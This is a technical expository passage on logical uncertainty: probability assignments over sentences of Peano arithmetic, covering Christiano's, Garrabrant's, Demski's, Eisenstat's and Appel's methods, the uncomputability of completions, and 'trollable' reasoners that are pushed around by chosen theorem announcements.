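where the sum runs over the sentences in S. Hahn's note prints this formula without the minus sign, which must be a slip. P log P is 0 when P is 0 or 1 and negative in between, so maximizing the printed version would push probabilities towards certainty. With the minus sign, and with equal weight on each sentence and its negation, the formula favours probabilities near 1/2. The conditions are linear and the quantity is strictly concave, so there is exactly one maximum and standard numerical methods can find it.

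Christiano developed the approach in a 2014 report, "Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics". According to the abstract in *New report*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute announcement, the report offers a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to first-order sentences and updating them on observations. The main technical problem is to relax logical consistency enough for a reasoner with limited resources while keeping useful inferences. For instance, if A implies B, coherence requires P(A) ≤ P(B) even before anyone has proved the implication. *Logical Induction*, a later paper on the same problem, lists Christiano's method among those that relax this requirement until the implication is proved.

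An Alignment Forum post, *a tractable interpretable formulation of approximate conditioning for pairwise specified probability distributions*, explains how the updating works. The reasoner keeps a changing collection of sentences φ1, …, φn and a table of the probabilities P(φi and φj) for every pair. Under any probability distribution over truth values, this table is *positive semidefinite*, which means that for any numbers c1, …, cn, if we multiply each entry P(φi and φj) by ci × cj and add up the results, the total is never negative. This is because the total equals the average of a square, where the number being squared is the sum of the ci that belong to true sentences.

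Christiano's algorithm treats the table as the covariance matrix of a multivariate normal distribution with mean zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, has a simple formula for two such distributions. When the reasoner learns that φ1 is true, the algorithm uses this divergence to choose the new table.

The algorithm stores and adjusts a finite table of probabilities rather than sampling completions, and some of the tables it permits do not come from any mixture of completions. Suppose three sentences each have probability 1/2 and each pair is true together with probability 0.15. Any two of them then have the same truth value with probability 0.3, so the expected number of agreeing pairs is 0.9. But at least one pair must always agree, because there are only two truth values. No mixture of completions can therefore produce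 this table, yet it passes the test of being positive semidefinite, even if we add a row for a logical truth.

We also can't get a completion by tossing a separate coin for each sentence, weighted by its probability in the table. In the toy theory with P(p) = 1/3 and P(q) = 2/3, separate tosses would make p true and q false with probability 1/9, which violates the axiom. Marking the sentences one at a time and updating the probabilities after each mark would require every update to return valid probabilities.

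The post examines this problem in a variant of Christiano's method. Under the original update, P(φ2 given φ1) need not equal P(φ1 and φ2)/P(φ1). The post restores this equality by using a normal distribution with the right means as well as the right covariances, but conditioning on two sentences can then give values outside the range from 0 to 1. If three sentences each have probability 1/3 and any two are almost never both true, then under the normal distribution their truth values, counted as 1 and 0, almost certainly add up to about 1. Conditioning on two of the sentences being true therefore gives the third a "probability" of about −1. The maximum-entropy distribution over actual truth assignments would avoid this, but according to the post, finding it is intractable for large collections of sentences.

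Relaxing the rules so that a reasoner can ignore an implication until someone proves it also leaves open what probabilities the reasoner should give before then. *Logical Induction* raises this objection to both Demski's method and Christiano's. A tractable algorithm is useful for a reasoner that has to act now, but labels that never contradict one another still require weights on completions.

### The best worst case

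Scott Garrabrant's rule chooses those weights by considering an adversary. We assign a probability to every sentence, and the adversary, who can see our assignment, picks a completion. Our *log loss* on a sentence is minus the logarithm of the probability we gave to its label in that completion. We average this loss over sentences drawn from μ, and the rule picks the assignment that minimizes the average in the worst completion. Exactly one assignment does this, and it is coherent, so it corresponds to weights we could use to draw a completion.

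Any incoherent assignment can be changed so that its log loss falls in every completion. In the toy theory, the assignment that lost money in the betting example was P(p) = 0.6 and P(q) = 0.5. If we change both numbers to 0.55, the product of the probabilities given to the correct labels of p and q rises from 0.30 to 0.3025 in A, from 0.20 to 0.2475 in B, and from 0.20 to 0.2025 in C, so the log loss falls whichever completion the adversary picks.

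The rule also sets a lower bound on the probability of every consistent sentence. Giving every sentence probability 1/2 produces a loss of exactly 1 bit in every completion, so the best assignment's loss never exceeds 1 bit. Since the loss on φ is weighted by μ(φ), a consistent φ must have probability at least 2^(−1/μ(φ)). This is far lower than the bound in Demski's process. If μ(φ) = 1/100, Demski's bound is 1/100 and this one is about 10^-30.

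If μ treats a sentence and its negation alike, the rule gives the same answer as Christiano's entropy formula under full coherence. Let P be the coherent assignment with the greatest entropy, and let h be its average log loss when the completion is drawn from P. Shifting a little of P's weight towards any one completion can't raise the entropy, and calculating the slope shows that P's loss in that completion is at most h. Any other assignment has an average loss of at least h over completions drawn from P, because P's own probabilities minimize that average, so its loss is at least h in some completion.

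For the toy theory, we can restrict the scoring to a few sentences and their negations and find the weights by hand.

| Sentences scored | A | B | C | P(p) | P(q) | Worst loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| p, q, and "not p and q" at half weight | 0.371 | 0.258 | 0.371 | 0.371 | 0.629 | 0.926 |
| p, q, and "not p and q" at equal weight | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.918 |

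If the rule scores only p and q, both get probability 1/2, and the axiom then forces B to have probability 0. A sampler using these probabilities would never produce B, although B is consistent. Also scoring "not p and q", which is true only in B, gives B a positive probability. If all three scored sentences have equal weight, the three completions are equally likely, because p, "not p and q" and "not q" are each true in exactly one of them and the rule treats all three alike.

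These equal weights still depend on which sentences we score. If we also score "p and q", which the axiom makes equivalent to p, then p in effect counts twice, and P(p) rises from 1/3 to about 0.40. Adding more sentences equivalent to p would bring P(p) closer to 1/2, its value when the random process always settled p first.

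## Why the labels can only be approximated

The random processes that build completions all include a step that no program can carry out, such as testing a set of sentences for consistency. For PA, Gödel's theorem in Rosser's form implies that no program can produce a completion by any other method either. If a program eventually printed every sentence of a completion and nothing else, we could check mechanically whether any φ belongs to it by waiting for the program to print φ or "not φ". The completion would then be a consistent theory that extends PA and has mechanically checkable axioms. By the theorem, every such theory leaves some sentence undecided, which contradicts its being a completion.

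### The consistent guessing problem

Scott Aaronson's blog post *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* gives a proof that uses only programs. The proof relies on a variant of the halting problem that Aaronson calls the *consistent guessing problem*. We are given a program that may return true, return false or run forever. If the program returns an answer, we must give the same answer. If it runs forever, we may give either answer, but we must give one.

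Suppose a program G solves this problem. We can then write a program Q that takes the code of any program M, asks G what M returns when run on its own code, and returns the opposite. Q always returns something, because G does. Now run Q on its own code. If Q returns true, G must have answered "true" about this very run, so Q returns false. If Q returns false, the same reasoning makes it return true. So G can't exist. (Aaronson later learned that Stephen Kleene's 1967 textbook has essentially the same argument.)

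We could solve the problem with a completion of PA by checking whether it contains the sentence "M returns true". PA proves the output of every computation that finishes, so the completion contains this sentence if M returns true and its negation if M returns false. If M runs forever, the completion still contains one of the two, so we still get an answer. Since no program can solve the problem, no program can output a completion of PA, even one that contains false statements about the ordinary numbers.

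Conversely, anyone with a consistent guesser could complete PA. For each sentence φ in order, we write a program that searches in parallel for a contradiction from φ and a contradiction from "not φ", each taken together with PA and the earlier choices. The program returns false if it finds a contradiction from φ and true if it finds one from "not φ". We then ask the guesser about this program, adding φ if it answers "true" and "not φ" if it answers "false". Since PA and the earlier choices are consistent, at most one search can succeed. If one does, the guesser has to match the program's output, so we add the sentence that is consistent with the earlier choices. If neither does, the program runs forever and both φ and "not φ" are consistent with them.

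Two problems have the same *Turing degree* if a solution to either would let a program solve the other. A *PA degree* is the degree of some completion of PA. Theorems collected in Soare's *Peano Arithmetic and Π⁰₁-Classes* (2016) imply that anything able to complete PA can also complete every other consistent theory with mechanically checkable axioms. So if ZFC is consistent, anything that can compute labels for arithmetic can also compute labels for the language of set theory.

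We could not use a guesser to run Demski's process, though, because the process must keep every sentence that is consistent with the earlier ones, and a guesser may reject such a sentence. We would still get a completion, but it would be drawn with the wrong probabilities.

### Easier than the halting problem

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program ever stops. Anyone who could solve it could also guess consistently, by running the programs that stop and answering "true" for the rest. Aaronson asked in the comments whether the reverse holds, so that anyone who could guess consistently could also solve the halting problem. Andrew Drucker sketched a proof that it doesn't, then found a gap in the sketch. A 1972 theorem by Carl Jockusch and Soare already implied that the reverse is false.

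The theorem is about trees. Soare's chapter describes one whose nodes at level n are ways of marking the first n sentences true or false. A marking stays in the tree at stage n if no derivation of fewer than n lines from the first n axioms refutes it. A program can draw this tree level by level. A marking with a hidden contradiction may have descendants for many levels, but its branch eventually dies. The infinite paths are exactly the completions of PA. (Logicians call the set of infinite paths through such a tree a Π⁰₁ class.)

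Jockusch and Soare's low basis theorem implies that every infinite tree of this kind has a *low* path. A path is low if a halting solver could also decide which programs stop when they can consult that path. PA therefore has a low completion. If a program could solve the halting problem by consulting this completion, a halting solver could decide which programs stop when they can consult a halting solver. This is impossible, because Turing's argument against ordinary halting solvers still works when every program can consult a halting solver. The low completion solves the consistent guessing problem but not the halting problem.

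Levin's *Forbidden Information* reports the stronger fact that any set of numbers a program can compute from *every* completion of PA is computable without any completion.

### Programs that toss coins

PA leaves many sentences open, and one conceivable way to label them is by tossing coins. Levin points out that coin tosses help with some tasks that ordinary programs cannot do. For example, they easily produce an endless supply of ever longer strings that cannot be compressed to half their length, which no program can print on its own. Some incomplete theories have no computable completion, yet a program can list pairs of axioms for them such that choosing one from each pair at random gives a completion with probability 99%.

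PA is not one of these theories. Jockusch and Soare proved in 1972 that a program with access to coin tosses has probability 0 of producing a completion of PA (recounted in *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes*, Bienvenu and Porter, 2014). The theorem covers all the completions together, so it doesn't follow just from each completion being uncomputable. A program that prints its coin tosses has probability 0 of producing any particular uncomputable sequence chosen in advance, but it produces some uncomputable sequence with probability 1.

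Bienvenu and Porter prove something stronger, which they trace to work by Levin and Frank Stephan. The set of completions is *deep*, which means that the chance of getting even a correct beginning falls towards 0 at a rate that a program can bound. The argument is easiest to follow for a single randomized guesser. We write 2,048 programs designed to defeat it. All of them run the same simulation, which works out what the guesser would answer about these 2,048 programs for each possible sequence of coin tosses. (A standard result called the recursion theorem lets programs refer to their own code in this way.)

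At the start, no program has returned anything, so every set of answers might be correct. The simulation waits until the answer sets that might still be correct have a total probability of at least 1/1,024. It then picks a program that has not returned yet. Either "true" or "false" has at least half of this probability as the answer for that program, and the program returns the other one. This makes answer sets with a total probability of at least 1/2,048 wrong. This step can happen at most 2,048 times, because the probabilities add up to at most 1, so there are always enough programs. After the last step, the guesser has a chance of less than 1/1,024 of being right about all of them.

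In general, 2^(k+1) programs bring the chance below 2^−k. Bienvenu and Porter apply the argument to a mixture of all randomized programs, so that one list of questions works against every guesser, up to a constant factor that depends on the guesser. They then show that the result also holds for completions.

A guesser can come close to the bound. Given any 2,048 programs, it picks a whole number from 0 to 2,048 at random, runs all the programs until that many have returned, and then answers "true" for the rest. If exactly that many programs ever return, all its answers are correct, so its chance of success is at least 1/2,049.

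Levin obtains a similar bound, roughly 2^−n, for answering all 2^n questions of n bits, and explains it in terms of information. A full set of correct answers carries nearly all the information about how many of the programs return, which can be about n bits. Computation and coin tossing can increase the information one has about a particular mathematical sequence only with small probability. Levin postulates that no physical process can increase it either, but acknowledges that this is unprovable. If the postulate is true, it also defeats Gödel's hope that mathematicians might settle every question by recognizing one new axiom after another as evident.

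These bounds apply only to getting all 2,048 answers right, so the theorem does not rule out a randomized program whose labels are nearly all correct.

### Probabilities that a program can approach

The completion probability P is no easier to compute than a completion. Suppose a program could compute some coherent P to any desired accuracy. We could then go through the sentences in order, keeping a conjunction F of our choices so far with P(F) > 0. The probabilities of "F and φ" and "F and not φ" add up to P(F), so at least one is positive, and sufficiently accurate calculation will reveal a positive one. We add φ or "not φ" accordingly. Everything with positive probability is consistent with PA, so we would end up with a computable completion. (If the labels only have to avoid contradictions that truth tables reveal, the probabilities can be computed to any accuracy.)

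We can still approach P, but without knowing how close we are. Garrabrant and colleagues call P *approximable* if some program takes a number n and a sentence φ and returns an estimate, and for every φ the estimates converge to P(φ) as n grows. The negative results above apply to programs that cannot take back their output, so they do not rule out an approximation, which can revise its estimates.

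Suppose we run Demski's process on a fixed infinite sequence of random sentences, but allow only t steps for each contradiction search. If the first sentence is contradictory, a large enough t will expose it. From then on, the process compares the second sentence with a correctly chosen set, so a large enough t will settle that one too. The same argument applies to each later sentence, so as t grows, the process eventually decides each one correctly and that decision no longer changes. But we can't tell when this has happened, because a longer search might always find another contradiction.

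To estimate P(A) for a sentence A, Demski's Monte Carlo procedure keeps a count y of runs that accept A, a count n of runs that accept "not A", and a time limit t, all starting at 1.

1. Start a run with no sentences beyond the axioms.
2. Draw a random sentence, add it to the list, and spend time t looking for a contradiction. If one turns up, remove the sentence.
3. Repeat step 2 until the list contains A or "not A".
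4. Add 1 to y if the list contains A, and otherwise add 1 to n. Then increase t by 1, clear the list and start a new run.

The estimate is y/(y + n). Demski argues that it converges to P(A) because every contradiction has a proof of finite length. As t rises, the chance that a run contains an undetected contradiction therefore falls towards 0, while the chance of a consistent run does not. The early runs are unreliable, but their share of the total also shrinks towards 0.

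### A refutation longer than the time limit

A small theory shows what goes wrong when the time limit t, the number of implications that a refutation may use, is too small. The theory has atoms p0 to p100, and its axioms are p0 and the hundred implications "p0 implies p1", "p1 implies p2" and so on, up to "p99 implies p100". Its only completion makes every atom true. A refutation of "not p100" has to use all hundred implications, because if we drop any one of them, we can make the atoms before the gap true and those after it false without contradiction. So if t is less than 100, "not p100" can't be refuted within the limit, even though it contradicts the axioms.

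Suppose the process draws only p100 and "not p100", with equal chances. In each of the first 99 runs, the check rejects neither sentence, so the run accepts whichever comes first. About half of these runs label p100 false, although it is a theorem. From the hundredth run on, the check rejects "not p100", so every run labels p100 true. On average, the estimate of P(p100) is 0.5 after 99 runs, 0.95 after 1,000 and 0.995 after 10,000. Someone who stops after 99 runs can't tell from the estimate whether p100 is undecidable or just has a long proof.

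A contradiction that the check misses can also affect other sentences. Suppose that the process can draw p50 and "not p50" as well, and that a run has accepted "not p100" at t = 60. If the run draws p50, the check derives p100 from it in fifty implications and finds a contradiction. If the run draws "not p50", the check derives p50 from p0 in fifty implications and again finds a contradiction. The run can accept neither sentence, so if A is p50, the run never ends and the procedure never reaches t = 61.

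Demski's convergence argument doesn't cover this case. The printed pseudocode would avoid the problem, because it ends a run as soon as it draws A or "not A", even if the check has just rejected that sentence. But it would then count a rejected sentence as accepted. It also conflicts with the accompanying text, according to which a run continues until the theory includes A or "not A", as in step 3.

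### A check that looks ahead

Algorithm 2, the time-limited algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, has a check that avoids such dead ends. Like their ideal process, it draws random programs that print lists of sentences. For a given n, it works as follows.

1. Start with the first n axioms of T.
2. Toss coins to get 2^n strings of 2^n bits each.
3. Run the universal computer on each string in turn for 2^n steps, and collect the sentences it prints.
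4. Add each list to the set if the result is "consistent enough", and otherwise discard the whole list.

The estimate for φ is the exact probability that φ ends up in the set. It has no sampling error, because a computer could in principle try every outcome of the finitely many coin tosses. But the number of outcomes grows very quickly with n. For n = 2 there are 16 tosses and 65,536 outcomes, and for n = 3 there are 64 tosses and about 1.8 × 10^19 outcomes.

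The check rejects a set if a proof of length at most 2^n shows that the set is inconsistent. It also rejects a set if, for some part S of the set and some sentence φ that S leaves unmarked, it would reject S both with φ added and with "not φ" added. The length of φ is also limited to 2^n. In the example, this second rule excludes "not p100" at a limit of sixty implications, because p50 and "not p50" both lead to contradictions. The check can apply the rule to its own results, splitting the chain repeatedly until each piece needs only one implication. It can therefore detect a contradiction whose shortest proof is far longer than 2^n.

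If a set passes the check, then for every sentence φ of length at most 2^n, we can add at least one of φ and "not φ" without making the set fail. A set that fails still fails after we add more sentences. So if the algorithm rejected both φ and "not φ" during a run, the current set at the later rejection would fail whichever one we added, which cannot happen if that set passes. As n grows, the chance that both sentences come up during a run approaches 1, and so does the chance that the algorithm accepts exactly one of them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the completion probabilities of their ideal process.

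The check never rejects a consistent set, but for any n it can accept an inconsistent one. Increasing n removes errors about any given sentence but leaves errors about others, because the bound on randomized guessers applies to this algorithm too.

### What this does to a training set

Labels produced in a finite time can therefore be wrong even about statements that PA decides. In a historical example that Demski takes from Gaifman, the seventeenth-century mathematician Marin Mersenne believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime. This belief, together with his other beliefs about multiplication, implies that 0 = 1. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that the number is not prime, and Frank Nelson Cole found its factors in 1903.

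Suppose the process draws "2^67 − 1 is prime" early on, and the check looks for a contradiction by trying the divisors 2, 3, 4 and so on. The smallest divisor above 1 is 193,707,721, so a check with time for only 100 million divisions finds nothing and the process keeps the sentence. Later it draws "193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 2^67 − 1". Anyone can confirm this equation with pencil and paper. But it plainly contradicts the sentence already in the list, so the process discards it and labels it false. An error about a sentence that is hard to refute has produced an error about one that is easy to prove. (The check in Algorithm 2 would catch this once n is large enough, because the equation and its negation both lead to short contradictions.)

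When a longer search exposes the mistake, the label of the sentence about primality has to change, and other labels may also be wrong. The process rejected other sentences based on that one, and may have kept some it would otherwise have rejected. Demski's procedure deals with this by starting each run from scratch. A developer who saved the labels from an earlier run would have to replace them and retrain the predictor, without knowing whether the new labels are final.

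Convergence also doesn't guarantee good estimates along the way. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an approximation could assign arbitrary probabilities to a theorem until it finds a proof, then switch to 1, and still converge to a coherent P. For a claim about a computation, such an approximation might give no useful estimate until the computation has finished. The definition of an approximation doesn't require it to give "the 10^100th decimal digit of π is 7" a probability near 1/10.

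Demski sees some advantage in the limited search. If the proof of a sentence is too long to find, the approximation treats it like an undecidable sentence and assigns it a probability based on the connections found so far. So a general statement that follows from the evidence by a very long proof would still tend to become more probable as its instances are confirmed. Demski adds that making this precise would require further assumptions about how the approximation works.

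## Checking only propositional consistency

A program could run Demski's sampler with a weaker consistency test, one that rejects a sentence only when truth tables show that it contradicts the sentences already kept. Demski's 2018 post *An Untrollable Mathematician* uses this test and leaves the rest of the process unchanged. The labels then contain errors even about theorems, so it matters a great deal how the sampler incorporates new theorems as people prove them.

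### What truth tables let through

To run the check, we replace each atomic or quantified part of a sentence with a letter, using the same letter for identical parts. For example, "all n have the property, or 0 = 1" becomes "a or b". A set of sentences is *propositionally consistent* if we can assign true or false to each letter so that every sentence in the set is true.

This check ignores what numbers and quantifiers mean. It accepts "0 = 1" because it treats the whole statement as a single propositional letter. As Demski notes in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, such a coding even misses that "for all x, x = x" and "for all y, y = y" are equivalent. Their texts differ, so they get different letters, and the sampler can label one true and the other false.

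Let a stand for "all n have the property" and b for "0 has the property". The truth table has a row where a is true and b is false, so the sampler can keep both a and "not b". It will never keep both if it draws "a implies b" first. If it draws "a implies b" after keeping both, it discards that sentence and so labels a logical truth false.

Suppose the sampler draws only from a, b, the link and their three negations, with equal probability. In 1/6 of runs it draws the negation of the link first, which makes a true and b false. In another 1/3 it starts with a or "not b", and half of those runs also end with a true and b false. In total, the sampler labels "all n have the property" true and "0 has the property" false in 1/3 of runs.

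We could try to prevent such errors by putting all logical truths and all axioms of PA into the set at the start, but the check would then become the full consistency test, which no program can perform. If PA refutes a sentence, it is a logical truth that certain axioms imply its negation, so truth tables would reveal the contradiction. The propositional check is computable only because it compares each new sentence with a finite list.

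### Computing the probabilities

Like the original sampler, this one settles φ as soon as it draws φ or "not φ". Every check now finishes, so we can calculate P(φ) to any accuracy.

For example, suppose φ and "not φ" each have a 1/100 chance of coming up on a draw. The chance that 350 draws miss both is 0.98^350, which is less than 1/1,000. We can also choose a finite list of sentences long enough that a single draw falls outside it with probability at most 1/350,000. The chance that any of the 350 draws falls outside the list is then at most 1/1,000. This leaves finitely many sequences of draws to go through. If we add up the probabilities of those that label φ true, the total is within 0.002 of P(φ).

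In practice, one would simulate random runs instead of listing every sequence. With 10,000 runs, the standard error is at most 0.005.

The check can still take a lot of computation. A truth table for k letters has 2^k rows, so 50 letters need about 10^15 rows. Programs called SAT solvers avoid writing out the table and handle many large cases quickly, but the problem is NP-complete, so a method that was fast in every case would also give fast methods for many other hard search problems. Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, objects that people are uncertain about hard problems of this kind. The sampler cannot represent that uncertainty, because it gives probability 0 to any formula that a truth table would refute, however large the table.

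### Pushing a belief up and down with true theorems

The usual way to incorporate a new theorem is to condition on it, which means discarding the runs that label it false. In the example with a and b, P(a) starts at 9/16. Conditioning on "a implies b" removes the runs where a is true and b is false, which lowers P(a) to 11/32.

That drop seems reasonable, since one way for a to be true has gone. But Demski shows that someone who chooses which theorems to announce can exploit such drops without ever announcing anything false. A reasoner who is open to this is "trollable". The version of the theorem that applies here, due mainly to Garrabrant, makes three assumptions about the reasoner's probabilities P:

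- a program can compute P;
- P is coherent as far as truth tables go;
- P gives no theorem of PA probability 0.

For any sentence x with P(x) strictly between 0 and 1, the troll can push P(x) as close to 0 or to 1 as it likes by announcing suitable theorems of PA one after another.

The proof begins by finding a theorem t with P(t given x) ≤ 1/2. Suppose there were none. Every theorem would then have a probability above 1/2 given x, and every sentence that PA refutes would have one below 1/2. By comparing probabilities with 1/2, a program could answer "true" for every theorem and "false" for every refutable sentence, and it would always give an answer. Such a program would solve the consistent guessing problem, which is impossible. (If we can compute P only to a chosen accuracy, the argument works with 2/3 in place of 1/2.)

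The troll now announces "x implies t", which is a theorem because t is. Conditioning on it removes the cases where x is true and t is false. x loses at least half of its probability while "not x" loses none, so the odds of x fall by at least half. The updated probabilities meet the same conditions, so the troll can find another theorem and repeat the step. If the odds halve exactly each time, P(x) falls from 1/2 to 1/3, then 1/5, then 1/9, and after ten announcements it is 1/1,025.

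To push P(x) up, the troll does the same to "not x". If each step exactly halves the odds of "not x", ten steps bring P(x) back to 1/2, and ten more raise it to 1,024/1,025. If x is undecidable and P gives every propositionally consistent sentence a positive probability, as the sampler does, no announcement settles x and the troll can continue forever.

Demski gives a familiar example of a single step. The Banach–Tarski paradox is the theorem that, given the axiom of choice, one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original. Learning this may make someone doubt the axiom.

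This problem matters even if a reasoner's beliefs about undecidable sentences don't, because the same steps work on sentences that somebody will later prove or refute. The reasoner can be almost certain of the wrong answer until the proof arrives. The problem can also arise without a hostile announcer. Demski's main worry is that a reasoner's own theorem prover might happen to find proofs in a misleading order.

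A follow-up from May 2016, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, sketches an argument that the troll needn't even search for suitable theorems. It can list all the theorems of PA as y1, y2, y3 and so on, and announce "x implies y1", "x implies y2" and so on in turn. Demski works with reasoners who condition on "PA proves t" instead of on t, but the argument is simpler in the direct case. After n announcements, the odds of x are

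P(x and y1 and … and yn) to P(not x).

If the first number did not fall to 0, P would give positive probability to the set of markings that contain x and every theorem of PA. These markings are all completions of PA. Since P is computable, a program could use coin tosses to draw a marking from P, and it would have a positive chance of producing a completion. Jockusch and Soare's theorem rules this out, so the odds of x fall to 0. This happens even if x is a theorem, as long as nobody announces x.

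Predicting the announcements doesn't help. A reasoner with far more computing power than the troll might know which sentence comes next and still end up with P(x) near 0. Proving the theorems before the troll announces them would work, since there would be nothing left to learn, but then the order of the reasoner's own proofs matters.

### Eisenstat's update

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes Sam Eisenstat's solution. It still uses the propositional sampler, but treats the random sequence of kept sentences as the order in which theorems arrive. When a theorem S arrives, the reasoner conditions on "S came next" instead of on "S is true".

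The rest of a run depends only on the sentences kept so far. So after the announcements S1, …, Sn, the new P(φ) is the chance that a sampler keeps φ if it starts with S1, …, Sn in its set.

Ordinary conditioning and Eisenstat's update differ on theorems of the form "x implies y", the kind the troll prefers. Such a theorem is automatically true in every run that labels x false, and ordinary conditioning counts all those runs in favour of "not x". Under Eisenstat's update, the reasoner supposes that the sampler drew "x implies y" itself before settling x, so runs that had already made x false no longer count.

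For example, suppose there are eleven atoms, x and y1 to y10, and the sampler draws each atom and each negation with probability about 1/22. Compound sentences are possible but rare enough to ignore. The troll announces "x implies y1" through "x implies y10". Ordinary conditioning keeps a run where x is true only if the other ten atoms are also true, so P(x) falls from 1/2 to about 1/1,025.

Under Eisenstat's update, the sampler starts with the ten implications and continues. If it reaches x before any of the other atoms, which happens in 1/11 of runs, x has an even chance. If it reaches x after j of them, all j must have come out true, which has probability 2^−j, and x then has an even chance. Averaging over the eleven possible positions gives

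P(x) = (1/22) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/1,024) ≈ 0.09.

The announcements still lower P(x), but far less.

The original sampler's bounds also carry over. Suppose the announced theorems neither imply nor refute φ by truth tables. Then φ could come next, with a chance of at least μ(φ), and "not φ" could come next with a chance of at least μ(not φ). (The chances may be higher, because the sampler redraws whenever it gets a sentence that contradicts its set.) So, as before,

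μ(φ) ≤ P(φ) ≤ 1 − μ(not φ).

Under Eisenstat's update, the sampler in effect starts again with a longer list after each theorem is announced, so these bounds still hold for every unsettled sentence, no matter which theorems came before.

### Convergence to completions

The probabilities also converge, whatever the order of the theorems. If the announcements eventually settle φ, then P(φ) becomes 0 or 1 and stays there, so we only need to consider the case where they never settle φ.

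Suppose μ(φ) = 1/100. We choose a finite set of sentences that includes φ and is large enough that each draw has only a 1/10,000 chance of falling outside it. The chance that the sampler draws a sentence outside the set before it draws φ is then 0.0001/0.0101, or just under 1%. So in more than 99% of runs, the sampler settles φ using only sentences from the set.

The sampler's treatment of those sentences depends on which ways of marking them true or false are still compatible with the announced theorems. There are finitely many markings, and once a theorem rules one out, it stays ruled out. After the last exclusion, further announcements can change P(φ) by less than 0.01. The same argument with a larger set of sentences works for any smaller tolerance, so P(φ) converges. The order in which the reasoner hears the theorems doesn't affect which markings are eventually excluded, so it doesn't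 affect the limit.

If the announcements eventually include every theorem of PA, the limit is a distribution over completions of PA. When PA refutes a combination of sentences, the negation of their conjunction is a theorem of PA, and once it has been announced, the contradiction can be found with truth tables. In the limit, the sampler therefore accepts and rejects the same sentences as Demski's original sampler with PA as its theory and the same μ, and its probabilities converge to that sampler's completion probabilities.

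A developer could therefore search for proofs for a while, start the propositional sampler with every theorem found, and use its output as labels. The labels would be propositionally consistent with those theorems, and a longer search would bring the labels' probabilities closer to the completion probabilities. But, as with Demski's Monte Carlo procedure, no program can compute in general how long the search needs to be.

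### How much protection the bounds give

The bounds are weak for nearly every sentence. Since the values of μ add up to 1, at most 1,000 sentences can have a value of 1/1,000 or more. If neither φ nor "not φ" is among them, the bounds allow P(φ) to be anywhere between 0.001 and 0.999. The bounds are this weak for all but finitely many members of any infinite family, such as "0 has the property", "1 has the property" and so on.

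The troll can use that freedom. Suppose x in the eleven-atom example were a very long sentence, so the sampler almost always settles the other ten atoms first. Then x can be true only if all ten come out true, and P(x) is about 1/2,048, even lower than the 1/1,025 from ordinary conditioning. Convergence guarantees that such swings eventually die out, but this may take a very long time.

Eisenstat's update also assumes that theorems arrive as random draws from μ, apart from the sentences that the check excludes. The bounds and the convergence hold even when this assumption is false, but the reasoner never notices that it is false. After a thousand announcements of the form "x implies y", the reasoner still expects the next theorem to be a fresh draw from μ. Demski reports a comment from a discussion at MIRI that compares this to watching someone pull coloured balls out of a ball pit. How much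 we can infer from the colours about the rest of the pit depends on whether that person is picking at random. Someone who could recognize a troll's way of picking theorems would give those theorems less weight.

The same rigidity prevents the reasoner from learning general patterns. In the March 2020 post *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, Demski calls Eisenstat's prior "dumb" because it doesn't allow for hidden rules. Under this prior, any law behind the observations will eventually be observed itself. By contrast, Garrabrant and colleagues' sampler, which draws programs, can assign a probability close to 1 to a program's whole output once enough of that output has been confirmed.

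Demski argues that this kind of learning conflicts with computability. Imagine a listener who hears a speaker state one sentence after another, and suppose the listener

- gives some probability to the speaker listing any set of sentences that a program can list;
- is certain of a sentence, given that the speaker states it;
- never gives a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to more than 1.

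The speaker might be listing the theorems of PA. This hypothesis makes distinctive predictions, so after enough of them prove correct, the listener can come to give it a probability above 1/2. The listener then expects to hear every theorem eventually, so they give every theorem a probability above 1/2, including those not yet stated. They give every sentence that PA refutes a probability below 1/2. A program that could compute these probabilities could again separate theorems from refutable sentences, which is impossible.

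Demski presents this as a sketch, labeled "Theorem(/Conjecture)", and acknowledges that it doesn't directly address trolling. But it shows what a computable alternative to Eisenstat's prior would have to give up. Demski would rather give up strict Bayesian updating, as *Logical Induction* does, because that method can take in information about any sentence in any order.

### Appel's attempt to learn further constraints

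Appel tried to add some learning to Eisenstat's prior while keeping it computable. Appel uses programs, called *constraints*, that read a list of sentences and accept or reject it within a time limit that depends on the list's length. Drawing programs that print sentences would not work, because a program can print φ later than any time limit we set. The truth-table check is one constraint. Another rejects any list that contains both "program t prints φ" and "not φ", which amounts to trusting program t.

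Appel's sampler keeps a pool of constraints and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random program. Add it to the pool if it keeps to the time limit and accepts the list of sentences so far, unless the sampler has expelled it before.
2. Draw a sentence φ, with φ and "not φ" equally likely.
3. Have every constraint in the pool judge the list with φ added and the list with "not φ" added. Expel any constraint that runs out of time or rejects both.
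4. Compare the total weight of the constraints that accept only φ with that of the constraints that accept only "not φ". Choose between the two sentences at random in proportion to these weights, add the chosen one to the list, and expel the constraints that rejected it.

When a real theorem is announced, it replaces the random choice. This eliminates competing constraints that contradict the theorem, but never a constraint that every theorem satisfies. Appel argues informally that the total weight of these competing constraints shrinks towards 0, so the sampler follows the true constraints for longer and longer stretches.

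Appel also hoped to replace the truth-table check with a constraint that takes less computation and that the sampler could learn. This constraint rejects any list that contains φ, some other sentences, and the statement that those sentences together imply "not φ". In an update to the post, Appel reports a gap in it. Suppose the list contains a, b, "a implies φ" and "b implies not φ", but neither φ nor "not φ". The constraint accepts this list. If the sampler then draws φ, the constraint rejects φ because of b, and it rejects "not φ" because of a. Step 3 therefore expels it. The truth-table check avoids this problem because it would already have rejected whichever of the four sentences came last.

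As theorems arrive, the sampler may learn that the easily checked constraint has held so far. But its simulations of the future almost always reach a dead end at some point, so it assigns probability close to 1 to the constraint eventually failing. Appel wanted a reasoner to be able to believe that such a constraint holds forever.

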